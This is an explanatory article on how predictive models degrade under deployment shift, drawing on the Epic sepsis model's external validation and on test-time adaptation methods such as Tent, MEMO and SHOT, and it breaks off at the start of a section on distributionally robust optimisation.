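# Test-time adaptation and distributionally robust optimisation for prediction under deployment shift, and why applied studies rarely use them

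## How predictions fail when deployment data differ from training data

A predictive model learns from past cases how inputs relate to an outcome, then estimates the outcome for new cases. Deployment shift is a difference between the data the model learned from, called source data, and the data it receives in use, called target data. This shift can make a model that tested well in development predict poorly in a hospital, a factory or a car. Two families of methods address the problem. Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, while distributionally robust optimisation changes how developers train it. Each has its own research literature, but applied studies seldom use either.

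### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of items from the patient's record into a probability. A penalty during training keeps the weights small. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

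Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, was not one of the three. Researchers there tested the model on about 38,500 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. The model flagged 18% of all inpatients but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis.

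Several explanations followed, not all of them involving deployment shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the evaluation's leaders, blamed the definition of the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh pointed out that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Michigan used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. The definition matters for other models too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one locally trained model against three standard definitions and got substantially different results.

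A related fault was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted and 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when scores from after the first sign of treatment were also removed. Shift cannot account for the fall, because the hospital and the model were the same throughout.

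Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold and skipped the tuning that should come before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but would not have raised the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

The remaining explanation, from an editorial published alongside the Michigan study, is that a model that succeeds in one setting or period may not suit another. Later evidence supports this. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 from a single team's evaluation of the same model at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish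 from other problems in very sick patients.

In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the spurious alerts to changes in the patients and in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The surge extended beyond Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. They did not measure accuracy, though, and hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards.

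Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems. The new version reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. Every site had fine-tuned the new version first, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of local data from that of a better model. Even after fine-tuning, the score at which the new version caught 60% of septic patients differed considerably between sites. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

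### Mortality models moved between hospitals

Death in hospital is much less disputable than sepsis, so studying mortality models shows more clearly how moving a model to another hospital affects its performance. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used records of US intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015. For each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a logistic regression on fourteen inputs from the patient's first 24 hours: twelve vital signs and laboratory results, age, and whether the stay was for elective surgery. They tested each model at the other hospitals. Every hospital contributed 1,631 stays, so that differences in sample size could not explain differences in performance.

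The typical loss in ranking performance was small. The median AUROC at an unfamiliar hospital was 0.80, and the median shift gap (performance on target data minus performance on held-out source data) was −0.018. The middle half of the gaps ran from −0.065 to 0.032, so some models ranked patients better at the unfamiliar hospital than at their own. Part of this spread is surely noise, since each run's held-out source data had only about 163 stays and perhaps six to fifteen deaths. But models trained at the hospital with the most stays, which also had an unusually low death rate, lost a median of 0.087 in AUROC.

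Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, held up less well. Singh and colleagues measured it with the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. The median slope at an unfamiliar hospital was 0.85. When they pooled hospitals into four regions and applied models from one region to another, the slope rose to 0.97 and the AUROC gap nearly disappeared. However, the regional models also had more training data, at 5,000 stays, so it is unclear whether the variety or the amount of data helped.

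The data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss in performance. The loss depends on which part of the distribution has changed, so the size of the change alone is not enough to predict it.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

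$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The usual types of shift each change one factor.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary-care practices, which changes the mix of patients on its wards. This is covariate shift if a rural patient has the same risk as an urban patient with an identical record.

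In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but the chest X-rays of people who have it look the same as in summer. Real shifts rarely fit this definition exactly. The same letter cites an X-ray model that generalised poorly between hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia. A difference in rates alone would be label shift, but a different type of pneumonia also changes how the disease looks on an X-ray, so P(X|Y) changes too.

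In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, so a cardiovascular model trained on data from before statins were widely used overestimates the risk of a patient who now takes them, unless statin use is one of its inputs.

These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule P(Y|X) equals P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so a change in the outcome rate ordinarily changes P(Y|X) as well, as *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out. What makes label shift special is that the change follows a simple pattern. If the outcome rate moves from π<sub>S</sub> in the source data to π<sub>T</sub> in the target data, everyone's odds change by the same factor:

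$$\text{target odds} = \text{source odds} \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

If the rate falls from 10% to 5%, each patient's odds are multiplied by about 0.47, so a risk of 40% becomes 24%. The same factor corrects every patient's prediction. This doesn't work for other concept shifts, such as one caused by a treatment that helps only some patients.

### Ordinary training, ranking and calibration

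Most models come from empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n labelled cases and a loss function ℓ that penalises wrong predictions, ERM picks the model f with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

That average estimates the loss on further data from the same source, but does not guarantee a similar loss on data from anywhere else. With enough data and a suitable loss, a flexible model approaches the source's P(Y|X). Under covariate shift this is still the right target, though the model may predict poorly for kinds of patient who were rare in training. Under label or concept shift the learned probabilities are wrong, however much source data the developers had.

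A model can rank patients correctly even when its predicted probabilities are wrong. Discrimination, which the AUROC measures, depends only on the ranking, while calibration depends on the probabilities themselves. In the label-shift example, the old model's predictions are too high for every patient. Multiplying everyone's odds by 0.47 corrects them without changing the ranking. The shift does not change the AUROC, because cases and non-cases each look as they did before.

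EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated mortality across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). In 2001 it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, against an actual 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual figure was 2.8%. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring AUROC alone would have revealed little of the problem.

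Poor calibration causes harm when a decision depends on a risk threshold. If doctors offer a biopsy to men whose predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overestimates risk will lead to many men having biopsies they do not need.

### Inputs without outcomes

When a hospital makes a prediction, it has only the inputs. If outcomes arrived promptly, it could compare them with its predictions and correct the model, but outcomes can arrive too late, for only some cases, or never. *STUDD* (2021) notes this problem and proposes a way to detect shift without outcomes.

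Labelled examples are also scarce in safety-relevant prediction, where a mistake can injure someone or let a preventable disaster happen. This includes clinical risk scores, medical imaging, machine failure, perception for driving, and natural hazards such as floods. When engineers replace a part early, they never learn when it would have broken. A car's cameras record far more than anyone will label, and a severe flood may come once in decades.

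Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts a trained model or its outputs after deployment to suit the unlabelled inputs arriving from the target setting. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is applied before deployment, and it needs labelled source data and a decision about which changes to guard against. DRO minimises the worst expected loss over a chosen set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, whereas empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss.

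Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal every change in patients' risk. In a hypothetical example, a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have high lactate, a blood marker associated with sepsis. Sepsis develops in 40% of those 200 patients and 5% of the other 800, for a total of 120 cases. A well-calibrated model predicts exactly these risks. The hospital then adopts a treatment protocol that halves the risk in the high-lactate group to 20%. Treatment starts after the blood test and is not recorded in the model's inputs.

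The next 1,000 patients have the same distribution of inputs as before, with 200 having high lactate. The model again predicts 80 cases among those 200, but only 40 occur. It still ranks higher-risk patients first, although its AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.66 because lactate now separates cases from non-cases less sharply.

If the relationship between the inputs X and the outcome changes but the distribution of X does not, a method that sees only X cannot detect the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives this argument in general form and tests it on simulated changes of this kind, where every label-free measure stayed at exactly zero. Suppose a new protocol at one hospital lowers the correct prediction for certain patients from 40% to 20%. A method that cut its prediction to 20% on seeing these patients' inputs would make the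 same cut at a hospital without the protocol, where 40% was still correct. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not need to detect the change, but it protects against it only if its designers included such a change in the ambiguity set.

Even when the inputs change, it may be impossible to tell from them which correction is right. Suppose 300 of the next 1,000 patients have high lactate, and there is no new protocol. If this is covariate shift, the risks are still 40% and 5%, and the hospital should expect 155 cases. If it is label shift, sepsis itself has become more common, the risks are about 69% and 15%, and the hospital should expect 309. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, without restrictions on the model, its accuracy on target data can be worked out only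 if the source distribution, the target inputs and an assumption about the shift together determine P(Y|X).

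## The case for adapting the model to unlabelled data

Unlabelled inputs are informative when there is good reason to assume a particular kind of shift, though they cannot show which kind has occurred. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the new images are darker and grainier. A radiologist would still give each patient the same diagnosis, so this is covariate shift. A few dozen images may be enough to show how the new machine differs from the old one, and test-time adaptation uses this information to correct the model.

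*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) makes the practical case with a similar example, a hospital vision system whose developers may not know which scanner it will be used with. Privacy rules may also stop hospitals from pooling their images for retraining. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) adds the example of a car in a sandstorm. The storm affects every camera frame for a while, so adapting the model to the early frames can improve its predictions on later ones.

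Developers who prepare a model in advance must guess how the deployment data will differ. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) notes that robustness gained by training on one disturbance, such as random noise, often fails to carry over to another. Unsupervised domain adaptation avoids the guess by training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but it needs both datasets at once and produces a model for that one target. Most TTA methods need only the trained model and the incoming inputs. This suits a hospital that buys its model from a vendor, since the vendor may withhold its training data to protect privacy or profit, as Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent*.

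Nearly all the founding experiments used photographs. ImageNet is a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller one with ten. Their corrupted versions, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, apply fifteen kinds of damage to the test images, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The damage does not change the correct labels, so the shift is covariate shift by construction. In a later survey of more than 400 papers, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) found that the large majority of methods address covariate shift.

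### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The simplest method leaves every learned weight alone. A neural network turns an input into numerical features, layer by layer, and many image networks standardise each feature in a step known as batch normalisation:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here z is the feature's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns in training. In normal use, μ and σ are averages stored from the training data.

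Suppose a feature had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, but has mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on images from a new scanner. Normalising with the stored training statistics leaves a value of 5 unchanged, far outside the range that the later layers usually received in training. If the model uses the new batch's statistics instead, the value becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is within that range.

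A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues mix the source and target statistics. For a batch of n images,

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_T$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The number N sets how many images' worth of weight the source statistics carry. With N and n both at 16, the feature above gets a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.5, and the value of 5 becomes about 2.2.

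Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which scores models by mean corruption error. This is the model's error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, so a score of 100 matches AlexNet and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, improved from 76.7 to 62.2 when it used statistics from all the images with the same corruption, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. With batches of only eight images, its score was 65.0. They tested 25 models in total, and every family of network improved, typically by about 10 points. The distance between the source and target statistics also correlated with the error rate, which supports the claim that unlabelled inputs carry information about this kind of shift.

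The gains depended on how the network had been trained. A larger network trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same design had first been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a still larger one got slightly worse. Training on very broad data may already provide much of the benefit of the correction.

Recomputing the statistics is the right correction if the shift has only moved and stretched the features, leaving their relation to the outcome intact. Otherwise it can remove information the model needs. For example, a sepsis model might standardise lactate using the hospital's new mean and standard deviation. This corrects the readings if a new laboratory analyser reports them too high, but it hides extra risk if lactate is higher because the hospital's patients are sicker.

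### Tent: training on the model's own confidence

Tent, short for test entropy, recomputes the statistics and then also adjusts γ and β. Without labels it cannot measure error, so it minimises the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

$$H(\hat y) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where p<sub>c</sub> is the predicted probability of class c. For a yes-or-no outcome, a prediction of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.61 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a prediction of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33. The maximum, 0.69, is at 0.5.

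Tent repeats the same steps for each batch:

1. Run the batch through the network, using the batch's own means and standard deviations.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy and its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
4. Take one small step that lowers the entropy, and keep the new values for the next batch.

Tent updates only the scales and offsets, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters and are shared by every input in the batch. Both restrictions limit how far the model can drift. If every parameter could change to fit a single input, the model could reach zero entropy by assigning all the probability to the class it already ranked highest. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update every parameter, it never beat the unadapted model.

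Lowering entropy pushes predictions away from the middle. If a yes-or-no prediction is p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

so a step down the gradient raises z when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. Considered alone, a prediction of 0.7 moves towards 1 and a prediction of 0.3 towards 0, whatever the true outcome. The method therefore works only if the model is already right more often than wrong about the inputs that drive the update, and if the classes form separate clusters, so that a boundary through a sparse region is likely to be a good one.

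Wang and colleagues found some evidence that confidence is linked to accuracy. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and error. But changes in entropy were only weakly correlated with changes in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22 across 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

The error rates still fell substantially. In the experiments below, Tent adapted each model to the unlabelled test images before the model classified them. CIFAR-100-C is a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes, and the rows for both datasets use the most severe corruption. The digit model was trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits.

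| Shift | Error without adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the new statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points gained, so entropy minimisation contributed little, though it mattered more for the digits. On ImageNet-C, where Tent adapted while predicting, its average error was 44.0%, against 49.9% with new statistics alone. The best training-time defence in the comparison, which combined adversarial noise with artistically restyled images, had an error of 47.4%. This is a strong result for advocates of adaptation, because Tent did not require retraining the model or preparing for any particular corruption.

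Tent also made some predictions worse. When the digit model was trained on handwriting and had to read house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The model was already getting about seven in ten answers wrong, so making it more confident probably reinforced its mistakes. Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 either, a test set made by repeating the procedure that produced CIFAR-10. Models make more errors on the new set, although people notice no difference. Nobody knows exactly what changed, which makes it closer to many real deployments than artificial blur is.

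### Test-time training with a second task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a different substitute for labels a year before Tent, in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The computer performs the rotation, so the correct angle is always available.

The network's early layers extract features that two branches share, one for recognising the object and the other for predicting the image's rotation. Training minimises the sum of the two losses on labelled source data. For each new image at deployment, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies, takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss to adjust the shared layers, and then classifies the image with the object branch. The standard version discards these changes after each image. The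 online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, so it accumulates information while the shift lasts.

Sun and colleagues explain when this should work. Let l<sub>m</sub> be the loss on the main task and l<sub>s</sub> the loss on the rotation task. A small step of size η that reduces the rotation loss changes the main loss by approximately

$$l_m(\theta - \eta\nabla l_s) - l_m(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s\rangle$$

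If the inner product is positive, so that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the main loss falls too. They prove a version of this for smooth convex losses. In their neural network, which is not convex, the average inner product correlated with the improvement across 75 corrupted test sets, at 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. But computing the main gradient requires the true label, so nobody can check the condition on cases whose outcomes are unknown.

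On the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C, online test-time training had an average error of 20.4% across the fifteen corruptions. An unsupervised domain adaptation method that had all the unlabelled test images during training averaged 22.6%. Online test-time training did better on 13 of the 15 corruptions, despite having less information. Sun and colleagues suggest that the domain adaptation method had to find features that suited both clean and corrupted images, whereas theirs no longer had to suit the clean ones.

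The gains on less artificial shifts were small. A network trained on ImageNet photographs classified 62.7% of video frames correctly. Adding the rotation task during training raised this to 63.5%, and online adaptation then raised it to 64.3%. On CIFAR-10.1, the extra training task reduced error from 17.4% to 16.7%, and adaptation reduced it to 15.9%, or 16 fewer errors on the 2,000 images.

A second task is useful only if solving it requires features that matter for the first. In another video test, adaptation did not help with aeroplanes. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane against the sky can look plausible at any angle. The 2022 masked-autoencoder version of test-time training replaces rotation with reconstructing hidden parts of the image, which avoids the problem of images with no obvious right way up. Test-time training also requires the developer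 to build in the second task from the start, so a hospital cannot add it to a model it has already bought.

### Pseudo-labels and class prototypes

Another approach trains the model on its own predictions, treating them as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels. Training on wrong labels can reinforce the model's mistakes. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) gives the example of an image whose five class probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the true class is the one at 0.3, training on the top prediction pushes the model towards the wrong class.

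SHOT (source hypothesis transfer) makes the pseudo-labels less dependent on individual predictions. It freezes the network's final classifier and retrains the layers that produce the features. For each class, it averages the feature vectors of the target images, giving more weight to images to which the model assigns a higher probability of that class. It then gives every image the label of the nearest average, so an image with an uncertain prediction takes the label of its cluster. It recomputes the averages from these labels and assigns the labels again.

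SHOT combines these labels with a loss that rewards predictions that are individually confident but varied overall:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\hat y_i) \;-\; H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i\Big)$$

The left-hand term is the average entropy, as in Tent. The right-hand term is the entropy of the average prediction. This second term is largest when the model uses all the classes equally, so it prevents the model from reaching low entropy by putting every example in one class.

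SHOT raised average per-class accuracy from 46.6% to 82.9% on VisDA-C, a benchmark in which models train on computer-rendered objects and then classify real photographs into twelve classes. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 58.2% on trucks but fell from 67.6% to 57.3% on cars. On Office-Home, which covers 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, minimising entropy alone reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5%. Adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%, and adding the pseudo-labels as well raised it to 71.8%.

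The diversity term would be dangerous in much clinical prediction because it favours an even split between classes. In the Michigan evaluation of Epic's model, fewer than 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so the term would push the predictions far too high. SHOT also makes repeated passes over a stored set of target data, so it cannot be used where predictions are needed immediately.

*Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) proposed a lighter method, T3A (test-time template adjuster), which changes only the final classifier and takes no gradient steps. Each class starts with a template taken from the trained classifier's weights. When an input arrives, the method adds its feature vector to a collection for the class that the original classifier predicts, and keeps only the vectors with the most confident predictions.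 The average of the collection becomes the class's new template, and the method assigns the input to the class whose template matches it best. This works if the existing features still separate the classes and most of the confident predictions are right.

Across four benchmarks that test on an unfamiliar visual style or location, T3A raised the average accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way from 68.6% to 70.1%. The average improved for all ten network designs tested, by between 0.6 and 2.2 points. But in a separate comparison using networks with batch normalisation, T3A lowered accuracy on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, from 41.7% to 39.5% with one network and from 45.8% to 44.6% with another. Iwasawa and Matsuo acknowledge that a model that can change at any time is hard to test thoroughly in advance, and suggest updating it offline for sensitive uses.

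### Adapting to a single input

Tent needs a batch, but a clinic may have only one patient to assess. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts to each input separately. It makes several altered copies of an image, averages the model's predictions over the copies, and takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image with the adjusted model and restores the old weights before the next image.

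Minimising the entropy of the average prediction encourages the copies' predictions to agree as well as to be confident. Suppose the model gives one copy a 99% chance of being a cat and another a 99% chance of being a dog. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. The model can reduce this only by making its predictions more consistent. The method therefore depends on choosing alterations that do not affect the right answer. That is easy for photographs, where a slight change of colour does not change which animal is shown, but much harder for patient records, where changing a blood pressure value may change the risk.

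MEMO reduced ResNet-50's corruption score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.9. Tent reduced it further, to 54.4, because it could learn about a corruption from many images. MEMO did better than Tent on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that was already trained for robustness. It lowered the transformer's score from 49.4 to 40.6, while Tent lowered it only to 46.8. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs with no common disturbance to detect, Tent raised the transformer's error from 73.9% to 82.1%. MEMO lowered it to 69.8%, but averaging the predictions over altered copies, without adaptation, lowered it slightly more, to 68.9%.

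MEMO requires considerable computation. With 64 copies, it took almost a second per image on ResNet-50, compared with 0.03 seconds for adjusting the normalisation statistics alone. Four copies took 0.1 seconds and kept much of the benefit. Restoring the weights after each image is also important. When Zhang and colleagues kept the changes from one image to the next in preliminary trials, the model tended to end up giving every input the same answer with full confidence.

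### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Under label shift, multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor corrects the predictions. When prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, for instance, a predicted risk of 0.50 becomes 0.32. The hospital needs the new prevalence to calculate the factor, but it has no outcomes to count. Two methods estimate the prevalence from the unlabelled inputs.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method in 2002 for estimating prevalence from unlabelled data, based on a general statistical technique called expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from the source prevalence and repeats two steps until the estimate settles. It corrects every patient's predicted risk to match the current estimate of prevalence, then averages the corrected risks to get the new estimate.

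In the earlier hospital example, the share of patients with high lactate rose from 20% to 30%. This raises the average of the uncorrected predictions from 12% to 15.5%, which becomes the first new estimate of prevalence. Correcting every patient's odds to match that estimate raises the average to 18.8%, and another round raises it to 21.7%. The estimate settles at about 31%, the prevalence that best explains the new mix of patients if septic and non-septic patients each look as they did before.

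The other method, black-box shift estimation, is due to Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018). It needs only the share of patients that the model flags and the model's error rates on labelled source data. If a model flags a fraction s of true cases and a fraction f of non-cases, and the new prevalence is π, then the share of all patients that it flags is q = sπ + f(1 − π). Rearranging gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

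Suppose the model flags 80% of cases and 10% of non-cases. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 17% of patients. If the flagged share drops to 13.5%, the estimated prevalence is (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations.

The closer s is to f, the smaller the formula's denominator and the more a chance fluctuation in q changes the estimate. Even with this fairly good model and 1,000 patients, sampling error alone gives the 5% estimate a 95% margin of about three percentage points on either side. The EM method extracts more information because it uses the whole range of predicted risks, but it requires those risks to have been well calibrated on the source data.

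Both methods can give badly wrong results if P(X|Y) has changed. If the rise in high lactate is really covariate shift, the original predictions were correct, and the EM correction wrongly doubles the expected number of cases.

### Keeping adaptation stable

Later methods mostly address weaknesses in Tent that appear when it runs for a long time or on a less orderly data stream. One weakness is that Tent can learn from poor examples, because the gradient of the entropy can be large and misleading when a prediction is very uncertain. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced EATA, which updates the model only on inputs whose predictions have entropy below a threshold. It also saves computation by skipping inputs that resemble ones it has already used.

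EATA addresses forgetting as well. A model that has adapted to fog may do worse when the weather clears, so EATA adds a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most on the original data:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{source}})^2$$

The weight ω<sub>i</sub>, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on parameter i. The usual calculation needs labelled source data. EATA instead uses unlabelled inputs from the source distribution and treats the model's own predictions as labels (*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, 2024). It still needs those inputs, which weakens the claim that adaptation needs no source data. *RDumb* (2023) notes that EATA's official code uses clean ImageNet validation images for this step.

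SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), is a response to collapse, the failure in which a model gives nearly every input the same confident answer. Like EATA, it discards very uncertain inputs. It also looks for parameters at which entropy stays low even after a small disturbance ε:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; H(\theta + \epsilon)$$

One bad update then does less damage because nearby parameter values give similar results. SAR also tracks a running average of the entropy and, as a last resort, restores the original parameters if the average falls below a set level, since very low entropy can be a warning sign even though Tent's objective rewards it.

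NOTE, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with the order in which inputs arrive. Wang and colleagues had shuffled their test images, so each batch contained a mixture of classes. But a car on a motorway may record only other vehicles for several minutes, and statistics from those frames reflect the motorway as much as the weather. NOTE therefore adapts to a small memory of past inputs, balanced across the predicted classes. It also adjusts the normalisation for an individual input only where that input's statistics differ markedly from the stored ones.

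CoTTA, which Qin Wang and colleagues also published in 2022, is for conditions that keep changing, such as a drive from sunshine into fog and then darkness. Small errors in the pseudo-labels can build up over such a sequence. CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly changing average of recent versions of the model, and when confidence is low, it averages its predictions over altered copies of the input. It also resets a small random selection of weights to their original values at each step, so that the model keeps some of what it learned from labelled data.

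These safeguards add settings, including entropy thresholds, penalty strengths and reset levels, that are hard to choose well without labels. Critical benchmarks have since tested how much of the reported progress remains when these settings are chosen without labels.

### Larger models and recent work

Adaptation can still help image models that have had better pre-training. Schneider and colleagues found that new normalisation statistics no longer helped networks trained on very large datasets. Rusak and colleagues went further by training the normalisation scales and offsets on entropy or pseudo-labels, and reported gains across model sizes, designs and training methods. To limit the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, they used a loss that stays bounded when the model disagrees with a label. Their best error rates were 17.4% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions,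 and 14.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with their baseline's 11.6% on ordinary ImageNet images.

Vision-language models can be adapted by changing the text prompt while the network's weights stay fixed. A model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". In 2022 Manli Shu and colleagues proposed test-time prompt tuning, which applies MEMO's idea to the prompt. The method makes altered copies of one image, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt to reduce the entropy of their average prediction. This raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points on datasets with natural shifts. The gain still depends on confidence being a good guide to correctness, but resetting the model afterwards only requires restoring the original prompt.

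The newest methods combine and extend the older ones. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds a further defence against collapse to SAR. It found that a failing model's features deteriorate along with its outputs, so it penalises features that duplicate one another or favour a single class. *BP-TTA* (2026) uses class prototypes where the shift keeps changing. Like T3A, it starts them from the trained classifier's weights and updates them with confident examples. Unlike T3A, it also trains the features to move closer to their class prototype, so a wrong assignment can alter the features as well as the final decision.

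Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe how researchers now also adapt prompts, small add-on modules called adapters, and the inputs themselves, in language models and robots as well as image classifiers. The survey also covers systems that learn from tools, users or their surroundings while in use. A robot that drops a cup gets evidence of its error from outside the model, which entropy cannot provide because it is computed from the model's own predictions. For a sepsis model, the nearest equivalent is a label, the patient's eventual diagnosis.

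## The case for training against the worst case

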